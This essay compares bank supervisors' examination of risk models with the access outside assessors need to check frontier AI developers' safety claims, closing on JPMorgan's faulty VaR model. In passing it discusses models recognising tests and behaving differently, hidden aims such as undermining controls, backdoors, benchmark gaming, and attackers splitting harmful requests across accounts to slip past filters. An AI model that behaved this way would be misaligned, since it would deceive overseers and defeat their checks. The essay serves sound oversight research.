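# What access supervisors need to check AI developers' safety claims: lessons from the examination of banks' risk models

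## Safety claims and the kinds of access needed to check them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish claims about how safe those models are, for example that a model cannot help with a certain kind of crime or that its filters stop dangerous requests. Anyone with a customer account can check some of these claims, but checking others requires things only the company has, such as unreleased versions of the model or the logs its staff kept while building it. Bank examiners have long faced the same problem with the statistical models that banks build to estimate their own losses, so banking is an obvious place to look for a method. In both fields, the question is how much an outsider must see to have good reason to believe what the firm reports.

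### Developers, assessors and supervisors

The developer trains the model and makes the claims about it. An outside assessor is a private or nonprofit body that tests the model, or reviews the developer's practices, without any public powers. Most assessors are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the staff of METR, one of the best known, at roughly 21 to 50 people, and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, at 15 to 20. A supervisor is a public authority that examines firms on a continuing basis, and its examiners can return even if the firm objects. Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute don't fit neatly into either category. The institute is public and has more than 100 technical staff, but it tests models because developers agree to it.

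In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside assessors "employee-like access", citing as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. The arrangement began with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but can show the material to someone who then publishes conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's comparison and rejects it, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

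Gyges is right on that point, however good METR's work may be. An embedded assessor, whose staff work inside the developer, sees only what the agreement allows. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in November 2026, states that the lab's staff may ask for more access as they go and that OpenAI decides whether they get it. Developers also have views on what assessors should look at. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for assessors. Among other things, OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

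### How a model gets its weights and reaches its users

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The developer trains the model by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. A formula called the loss function scores each prediction. The training software then uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction in which to shift every weight to improve the score, and makes a small shift. Over trillions of tokens, these shifts produce a model that can continue almost any text.

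That first stage, pre-training, does not produce a usable assistant. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Staff save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They may also keep a helpful-only version, which was not trained to refuse and so answers nearly any request.

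The finished model answers a prompt by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token and repeats the process for the next one. Many recent models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it.

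Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), without access to its weights. The model they use is part of a larger system, which also includes a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, and classifiers, usually smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. The system may also include tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a long task step by step. Changing any of these can change the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

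### Five kinds of safety claim

A *capability ceiling* is a claim that a model cannot do something, for example that a small new model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The claim covers any prompt or tool that anyone might use with the model, while a test covers only what the testers tried. Brundage and colleagues offer a much narrower sample conclusion for a short audit of such a claim, which is that in three weeks of testing over an API, the auditors found no evidence that the system could do it. Supporting the broader claim depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, and nobody can be certain that this effort is complete.

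A *disposition* claim concerns what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. One example is the claim that a model pursues no hidden aim, and in particular does not try to undermine its own alignment (its fit with what its developers intend) or the controls around it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of almost exactly this claim by a team of six, who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence for such a claim if the model can tell it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, and that Apollo Research raised the concern that evaluation awareness might explain them.

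A *safeguard* claim is about the system around the model. For example, a developer may say that its classifiers block requests for help in making a biological weapon. The model itself may be able to answer them. Testers need the classifiers switched on to see whether they block the requests, and switched off to see how much the system's safety depends on them. Privileged access makes one part of this claim harder to check. Some attackers break a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine a test of whether the developer catches this. For that test, testers are better off with ordinary accounts and legal protection for breaking the terms of use.

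"We monitored every major training run" is a *process* claim, meaning that it concerns what the developer's staff did. Checking it requires logs, staff testimony and records of computing power, because questioning the finished model can't settle it. The word "every" is the hardest part to verify, since an examiner can confirm that staff monitored ten runs without knowing whether there were others. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors with years of access might look for undeclared runs by comparing the firm's total computing power with its declared uses. A large undeclared run would show up as a gap between the two.

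The last claim is *identity*, that the model assessors tested is the one customers use. Developers often hand models over before they have finished training them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says it also supplied early checkpoints for GPT‑5. Assessors can compare the early and final versions only if they receive both, and those who receive only an early checkpoint have not tested the product itself. The model in use can also change after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers under heavy load sometimes substitute a weaker model, or one whose weights have been rounded to save computing, without telling anyone. If the identity claim is false, findings about a capability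 ceiling or a disposition may no longer apply to any model in use.

### Two ways of sorting access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, model information and time. They describe model access using a scale common in the field. Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them.

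Even limited access to a model's internals can help an assessor detect dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous one-token answer. An assessor who samples 100 replies has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). An assessor who can read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, can see the 1 per cent chance after a single query. The gain is smaller for long answers, because a model can phrase the same content in many ways.

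Information also comes in grades. For internal test results, the lowest grade is a bare statement from the developer. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The next grade covers methods and sample sizes, and the highest covers full reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues then combine the three parts into levels called AL1 to AL3.

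| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers |
| Information | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | AL1 plus deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
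| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Reading of "appropriate" access | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, this can mean any of the three phrases in the row, but the Code doesn't describe the access each involves. Charnock and colleagues do describe it. They interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1 from signatories, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

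A weakness of their reading, which they partly concede, is that they based the levels on public information about what access developers had already granted. Fine-tuning counts as state of the art because developers have allowed it before. A breakdown of the training data is included only at AL3, in part because no frontier developer appears to have disclosed more than the AL1 items. If all developers began granting less access, the standard for "best practice" could fall too.

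Riskier releases also need higher levels of access. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL2 for a significant jump in capability. The levels are not matched to kinds of claim, and Charnock and colleagues leave to future work the question of when an assessor needs deeper access. They do say that one part of access cannot generally substitute for another. For example, an assessor with the full training dataset but only black-box access to the model will still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.

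*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in the same month and shares two authors with the Charnock paper, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood. It uses the same colours and adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box", for documents, data and other resources beyond the system itself. But the two papers sort several permissions differently.

| Permission | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
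| Reading the chain of thought | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Using a helpful-only version | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | White-box | Outside-the-box, with no separate entry |
| Seeing full activations | White-box | White-box |
| Seeing training data | Model information | Outside-the-box |

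Fine-tuning is hard to classify because an assessor can change a model's weights without necessarily seeing any of them. It belongs near the white-box end if permissions are sorted by how deeply they reach into the model, but elsewhere if they are sorted by whether the assessor can look inside. Both approaches are defensible, but a rule that grants "grey-box access" would include the right to fine-tune under one paper's definitions and exclude it under the other's. Brundage and colleagues are not fully consistent themselves, since their lowest grade of audit pairs black-box access with chains of thought and logits, which their glossary treats as grey-box. A supervisor drafting a request would do better to name the specific permissions needed than to use these labels.

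Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how far a sceptic can rely on an audit's conclusions, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what a developer hands over. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely accept the company's statements, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes months, includes staff interviews and costs around $1 million or more. Auditors at this level can catch a developer that reports only its favourable test results, but not sophisticated fraud. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible.

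### How long assessors have had

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and those tests were too short to meet AL1. In three weeks or less, assessors can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests for the model or repeat tests that failed. They also lose some of that time. Brundage and colleagues list API faults that appear only after hours of running a benchmark, tight caps on the number of queries, and model updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results.

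During a testing window of 20 business days, the developer may keep changing the model, so the assessor's copy is out of date by launch. A supervisor who wants a longer window for thorough tests of a capability ceiling therefore has to do more to check that the model tested is the model launched.

By late 2026 some access periods were much longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December, or about 30 working days minus holidays. In that time Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, along with selected internal evaluations and documents from safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe).

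Four months is generous by past standards, but the extra time helps less if evaluators cannot see the evidence that would settle the question. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and it is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of OpenAI's promise. In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and other researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

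### Whether the claims are firm enough to check

All of this assumes that there is a claim to check, which Cotra (2026) doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR, writes only about the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems, and argues that developers' statements about it are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers the important questions. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught a model to behave well or only to do well on the benchmarks.

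In January, Brundage and colleagues observed that outside work on frontier models mostly measured properties and seldom confirmed specific claims, partly because companies had made few claims specific enough to confirm. They give "we thought about safety before deploying this system" as an example of a claim not worth verifying. They propose judging developers against standards as well as against their own claims. If Cotra is right, nobody can yet write such standards for loss of control, because there is no shared understanding of the risk or of how well current precautions work.

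Cotra first wants investigators to produce evidence. They would form hypotheses about risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival developers could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the argument, and readers could spot an assessor who was careless or too friendly. Cotra admits that full openness is not possible. For example, METR's own report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code.

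The objection applies more strongly to some of the five kinds of claim than to others. Identity claims are already precise, since the weights and settings either match or do not. "We monitored every major training run" becomes checkable once somebody defines "major" and "monitored". A claimed ceiling on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks needs an agreed set of tasks and a success rate that counts as reliable. The objection is strongest against the disposition claim, because there is no settled way to measure hidden aims. Apollo's pilot shows one way to start, by breaking the claim into four narrower questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Reassuring answers to all four would still leave some doubt about the original claim, but evidence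 on any of them could count against the developer.

If Cotra is right, the kind of access needed also changes. To verify a stated claim, an examiner needs only the model version, records and time relevant to it. An examiner investigating an open question cannot list in advance what will be relevant, and so needs to be able to run new experiments and ask for more access, which OpenAI's agreement with Transluce leaves to OpenAI to decide. Before choosing an access level, a supervisor would therefore have to make the developer restate its claim, specifying the model version, the conditions under which the claim holds, and a result that would count against it. If the developer cannot do that, the examiner has no claim to verify, and the case for open-ended access is strongest.

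## How examiners review a bank's internal risk models

A bank's internal risk model produces estimates precise enough to check. For example, the bank might estimate that 1 per cent of a group of borrowers will default within a year. Its supervisor knows which version of the model produced the estimate and which loans it covers, and will eventually see how many of the borrowers defaulted. The bank has a reason to want a low estimate, because a lower one lets it hold less capital.

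### From a default probability to a capital requirement

Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks need more of it for riskier loans. A bank can measure the risk using standard weights that regulators set or, with its supervisor's permission, its own models. For loans, these models mainly estimate the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank never recovers.

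A formula from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, converts the two estimates into capital. For home loans, the capital needed per euro lent is:

LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how far borrowers tend to default together, and the rules fix it at 0.15 for home loans. The N term gives the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults of an average year, which the bank should already have covered from its income and provisions.

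If a bank has lent €1 billion to home buyers and loses 20 per cent of any loan that defaults, its capital requirement depends on the default probability as follows.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| After subtracting PD | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Multiplied by an LGD of 20% | 2.01% | 1.25% |
| Capital for €1 billion of loans | €20.1 million | €12.5 million |
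| Risk-weighted assets (capital × 12.5) | €251 million | €156 million |

Supervisors usually quote the last row of the table. The basic minimum is 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which gives the same capital figure as before. Halving the estimated probability of default for the same borrowers cuts the capital requirement by 38 per cent.

The estimate comes from the bank's own history. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), supervisors should verify that a bank bases its PD on the long-run average of yearly default rates. A bank that left a recession out of that average might estimate a PD of 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An examiner who could only feed borrowers' details into the finished model would get the lower figure and have no way to tell that years were missing. The table of yearly default rates would show the omission.

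### From application to decision

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) sets out the stages of a review. In June the ECB (2026) announced a revised version, due by the end of the year, to clarify some of the processes.

Most reviews begin when a bank applies for the approval it needs to use a new model, make a material change to an old one, or extend a model to new kinds of loan. The bank can often submit a set of templates beforehand, and the ECB tells it whether it looks ready to apply. After the bank applies, the ECB appoints a head of mission to lead the investigation. Supervisors who deal with the bank all year may join the team but may not lead it. The bank normally gets at least five working days' notice, though the ECB can arrive unannounced if it has to.

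Before the first meeting, the team asks for documents and data, usually including the bank's organisation chart, its written procedures and "data tapes" (files describing the loan portfolio). For a first application, European law also requires supervisors to read the minutes of the bank's management bodies and committees, along with reports from its validators and internal auditors, and to interview staff or take written statements from them. The documentation must be detailed enough for a third party to replicate the model's development. Supervisors should also check that the bank keeps a register of the model versions it has used over at least the past three years.

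On site, the inspectors compare the documents with what people do. They interview staff, with at least two inspectors present at any significant interview, and walk through a process to confirm that the bank follows it. They sample individual loans and may extrapolate from them. They check the bank's data by recalculating figures or writing to the bank's counterparties for confirmation. They also ask the bank to run its model under past or hypothetical market conditions.

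The inspectors grade each finding by its impact, from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). Other ECB staff check the draft report for consistency before the bank sees it. The bank then discusses the draft at an exit meeting and has two weeks to comment in writing. The head of mission responds to the comments in an attachment to the final report.

A specialist division of the ECB, not the inspection team, drafts the decision. The bank again has a right to be heard, usually within two weeks. A decision can contain a condition, which suspends permission until the bank has fixed a problem, or an obligation, which lets the bank keep using the model but sets a deadline for the fix. It can also contain a limitation, which restricts or modifies the model's use. In the example above, the ECB could order the bank to calculate its capital with a PD of 1 per cent. Recommendations have no legal force, but a bank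 that breaches a limitation or misses a deadline may lose its permission.

Since 1 October 2026 the ECB (2026) has let many banks apply most material changes to their credit models before inspectors have examined them. A bank can do so soon after submitting a complete application, provided that its own control function credibly confirms that the new model meets the rules. Until the examination, risk weights cannot fall below 98 per cent of their previous level. The bank in the example could switch to its new model at once, but its requirement would drop only from €20.1 million to €19.7 million.

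This floor is a useful idea for AI supervisors because it would let them permit the use of a model without giving credit for claims that no outsider has checked. They can also learn from the reason for the reform, which was that banks were in effect setting the inspectors' timetable. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and banks' own requests triggered more than 90 per cent of them. An AI supervisor who examined models only when developers released them would likewise be letting developers set the timetable.

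### Code, data and reruns

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), was in force until April 2026 and gave them less direct contact with a bank's model than ECB inspectors have.

| | ECB inspectors | OCC examiners under the 2021 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Any document within the scope of the inspection, with the right to copy it | Policies, minutes, and samples of model documentation and validation reports |
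| Loan data | Data tapes, databases and samples of individual loans | Evidence that the data suit the model's purpose |
| Code | Read-only access to relevant IT systems, tools and files | Evidence that the bank checks its code, restricts who can alter it and logs every change |
| Reruns of the model | The bank runs tests on request, and inspectors recalculate figures | The bank's own test plans and results |
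| Staff | Explanations from anyone, at any rank | Discussions with managers and developers |

OCC examiners mostly judged whether the bank had checked its own model properly, and could ask the agency's economists for help case by case. ECB inspectors examine the bank's systems more deeply, but they must refuse any access right that would let them modify its documents or data. In AI terms, ECB inspectors have something close to white-box access, plus internal records, but nothing like permission to fine-tune.

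When the bank does the reruns, inspectors depend on it to use the right version of the model with the right settings. They can reduce this dependence by recalculating some of the results from the underlying data. That works for a formula with a few dozen inputs, but an AI supervisor could not recompute a frontier model's answers by hand. The supervisor would need either the means to run the model or good evidence of which model the developer ran.

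Banks also buy models, and a vendor may not want to reveal how its product works. Even then, the European regulation requires supervisors to verify that they have "full access to all relevant information". It also bars a vendor that helped develop a model from validating it, with a narrow exception for data pooled across banks. American guidance has been more accommodating. The 2011 text reproduced in the OCC handbook accepted that banks might not see a vendor's code, and advised them to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output moves) and on comparison with other models. The agencies treated this black-box testing as a fallback for when better evidence was unavailable.

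### The three parts of validation

A bank is responsible for validating its own risk models, and the examiner checks how well it has done so. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts.

*Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design. For the home-loan model, a validator would examine why the developers chose certain variables, whether the data resemble the bank's current borrowers, and how much the model depends on judgement. Where the theory is hard to assess directly, the guidance suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others.

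In *outcomes analysis*, the validator compares the model's output with what happened. If the model predicted 1,000 defaults among 100,000 borrowers and 1,900 defaulted, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model. The best-known method is backtesting, in which the validator makes this comparison with data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

*Ongoing monitoring* lasts as long as the model is in use, because a bank's products and customers change. A model built on data about salaried borrowers may fail when the bank starts lending to the self-employed.

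A validator needs development records to judge a model's design, loss records to analyse outcomes, and a steady supply of current data to monitor the model. Someone who has only the finished model can do little of this work.

The guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, had the same three parts. It also included effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. SR 26-2 replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, withdrew the examiners' handbook.

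The new guidance is not itself enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if a bank breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices because it manages its models poorly. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

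In a footnote, the agencies now exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the scope of their guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is the most awkward change for anyone hoping to borrow from banking. Older kinds of machine learning remain within the scope. The 2021 handbook was broader, advising examiners that a bank should manage any AI according to the risk of the job it did, whether or not it counted as a model. The agencies have not yet applied their own method to generative AI, even inside banks, but they haven't concluded that the old principles fail for it. They still expect banks to find suitable controls, and they plan to ask for public comment on how banks use generative AI.

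European supervisors have moved cautiously towards machine learning in capital models. In its revised guide to internal models, the ECB (2025) clarified how banks may use machine learning. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the ECB wants such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

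### What 200 on-site investigations found

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors suspected that banks' models produced different results for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2016 the ECB began a review of the models that lasted more than four years. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which together held more than 85 per cent of the assets of the large banks it supervises. Inspectors reviewed almost all the approved models for market risk (losses from price movements) and counterparty risk (losses when a trading partner fails). There were too many credit models to review them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or whose performance caused the most concern.

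The inspectors made over 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them of high severity (F3 or F4). The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, some still in preparation when it published the report, and 74 per cent of the decisions contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of 12 per cent for the models concerned. Banks must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so this increase would require about €22 billion of capital. The banks' ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

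Even so, the ECB concluded that banks could go on using their models. Many of the problems concerned particular steps in the work:

- In models for lending to households and small firms, 67 per cent of investigations produced a high-severity finding on PD. Where inspectors examined LGD, the figure was 95 per cent.
- Every investigation of LGD for this kind of lending found fault with how the bank had calculated its past losses on defaulted loans.
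- About 60 per cent of market-risk investigations led to a high-severity finding on the method for estimating trading losses.
- All the counterparty-risk investigations found weaknesses in validation or governance.

Examiners could have found some of these problems by querying the models. Many of the household models were poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones, and an examiner could have seen this by comparing the models' scores with a list of who had defaulted. But a bank calculates its past losses before it has a model to query. If it leaves out the legal costs of recovering a debt, the model's estimates will be too low but will match the bank's data, so queries won't reveal the error. Queries also won't reveal weak controls over data, which the inspectors checked in every credit investigation, or validators who aren't doing their work.

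The review is therefore good evidence that documents and data reveal serious faults that a model's output alone would not. It doesn't measure how many, because the inspectors had documents, data, systems and staff at the same time, and the ECB did not compare their findings with those of a team that could only query the models. The ECB calls on-site work the most effective tool for confirming that a model is adequate, but it ran the project and so is not an independent judge.

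The totals have other limitations. Findings record departures from the rules, and the ECB attributes some of them to unclear guidance or to different national readings of the same rule. The extra €275 billion shows that supervisors made banks more cautious, but not that the models became more accurate. Testing that would require comparing the corrected estimates with later losses. Because the ECB picked credit models partly for their doubtful performance, the rates of severe findings probably overstate the problems in credit models generally.

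### The argument from banks to AI developers

One reason to examine AI developers in the same way is that a firm that gains from a favourable result should not be the only one to check it. A bank that estimates a low probability of default (PD) can hold less capital, and a developer that declares its model safe can release it sooner. A supervisor can calculate the bank's gain and take it back, as the ECB does with its 98 per cent floor. No formula links a claim about an AI model's hacking ability to a requirement of a particular size, so an AI supervisor is left with blunter measures, such as forbidding certain uses, but the case for an outside check is no weaker.

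The argument also assumes that outsiders can judge a model they neither built nor own if they can see the records and question the staff. The ECB's review supports this for banks, whose models consist largely of choices that somebody made and can explain. With a frontier model, an examiner could learn from a complete account of the training what the developer did, but could not use it to predict how the resulting billions of weights will respond to a new prompt. Under European law, a bank's documents should make it possible to replicate the development of its model, but doing the same for a frontier model would mean repeating an enormously expensive training run. Records are therefore likely to be more useful for checking AI developers' claims about their processes than their claims about what a model can do.

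Much of the confidence in bank supervision exists because supervisors can compare a bank's numerical estimates with its later losses. Many AI harms are too rare or too new for this comparison. For example, if nobody used a model to build a biological weapon for a year, that would be very little evidence about whether the model could have helped.

Banks have a milder version of this problem in lending to large companies and other banks, where defaults are scarce. The ECB found a high-severity fault in the estimates of PD or LGD in 96 per cent of its investigations of these portfolios, partly because banks had too few cases of their own. It made greater use of limitations for them, and the Basel Committee's later standards no longer allow banks to model LGD for some of these portfolios. Even with full access to the records, supervisors relied less on the models. A supervisor of AI developers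 might reasonably likewise rely less on a confident claim about a very rare harm.

Banks often cannot backtest the systems they use to detect money laundering, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place. According to the OCC handbook, a bank can instead sample the transactions that its system did not flag and check how many it should have flagged. A supervisor could test an AI developer's misuse filters the same way, given access to a sample of the conversations they let through. This would help with harms that people know how to recognise, but not with ones that nobody has thought of.

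Bank examination also depends on models staying in use long enough for banks to act on the findings. The ECB gave banks 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40 per cent of the obligations it imposed, and longer to meet about another third. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Findings about the old model's behaviour might not apply to the next one, though findings about the developer's records, staff or monitoring still could.

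The comparison is weakest on whether a model behaves the same way when it is being tested, a question bank examiners have never had to consider. A credit model produces the same output for an examiner as for a loan officer, so the examination's results also hold for ordinary business. Nobody can assume this of a language model, because it may recognise a test and behave differently (evaluation awareness). Rerunning the test won't help if the model recognises it each time. Bank examiners do know that people behave differently under inspection, so they check what staff tell them against files that predate the examination. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to compare its behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use.

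## Independence of the people who check

An assessor could read every log a developer keeps and still write too favorable a report because of a friendship, a fee or fear of not being invited back. Nearly everyone in this debate wants independent checks, but a checker can be more independent in some ways than in others. Independence can refer to whom the checker answers to, who pays, who chooses the method, whether the firm can take the access away, or whether the checker may publish.

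### Five senses of independence

A checker's *reporting line* consists of the people who set their work and decide their pay and promotion. A bank's validators should not report to the head of the business whose model they review. Almost by definition, an outside assessor's staff report to nobody at the developer, but they may still have friends there. A supervisor might have to choose between an expert who once shared a house with the people who trained a model and a stranger who has never tested one.

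The expert is the better choice for checking a claim that the model has no hidden aim. The stranger may run a standard test, fail to notice that the model recognised it, and report no problem. The expert's friendships may soften the report, but missing a fault also favours the developer, and the supervisor can reduce the effect of the friendships, for example by having a second team reanalyse the same transcripts. The stranger may do better at checking a claim that staff monitored every major training run, because comparing a list of runs with a list of monitoring records takes patience more than expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

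A checker's independence depends less on who provides its support than on who can cut it off and whether the checker could manage without it. The ECB pays for its supervision with fees that it charges the banks, but a bank can't withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding, or hire a cheaper supervisor. An assessor that takes no fee but relies on a developer's free computing may be in a weaker position, because the developer can stop supplying it.

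*Choice of method* covers what to test, how, and on which version of the model. Suppose one assessor may read everything about a single training run that the developer selected, while another may run any test but only through a customer account. The customer account is enough to check a claim about safeguards, because the assessor can use it to attack the developer's filters as a criminal would. The records of the run are much better evidence of how training shaped the model, unless the developer selected that run because it showed no problems. Neither assessor can confirm a claim about every training run.

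*Security of access* matters most when an assessor finds something bad halfway through a visit and needs the remaining time to understand it. A bank can't end an ECB inspection at that point. An assessor who knows that a developer can end visits may ask fewer awkward questions, even if the developer never ends one. Giving the assessor the right to announce that a developer cut a visit short would make doing so embarrassing, but it wouldn't recover the missing evidence.

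Bank examiners have little *freedom to publish*, since they must legally keep most of what they learn about an individual bank confidential. They can still be effective because they can order the bank to change, whereas a private assessor has few ways to apply pressure other than publication.

Partial restrictions are harder to judge than outright bans. Before publishing a post about OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a family of models with downloadable weights, METR (2025) let OpenAI review it. METR changed none of its conclusions but removed a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The reference was in a passage on how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clearer risk thresholds. Readers therefore got METR's honest view, but less of the material they needed to check it.

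### How JPMorgan's validators approved a faulty model

JPMorgan Chase's validators worked outside the business they were checking, but in January 2012 they approved a model that halved the measured risk of a portfolio that later lost at least $6.2 billion (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013).

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested spare deposits. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The bank limited their risk using value-at-risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

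1. In late 2011 an analyst in the CIO, who had never built a VaR model before, submitted a new one to the bank's Model Review Group.
2. In mid-January 2012 the traders' growing positions pushed the CIO over its own VaR limit and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, for four days in a row. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. CIO staff pressed the reviewers to finish, since the new model would end the breach.
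3. The reviewers did only limited backtesting, partly because the CIO lacked the data for more. They knew that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied figures in by hand. They approved it at the end of January on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, which it did not do.
4. The CIO's VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million. This gave the traders room to take more risk, and they used it.
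5. In May the bank went back to the old model. It corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own inquiry later found an arithmetical error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 1.00 to 1.10 per cent, the spreadsheet should have given 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5 per cent, but it gave 0.10 ÷ 2.10, or 4.8 per cent. The error halved every measured movement, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

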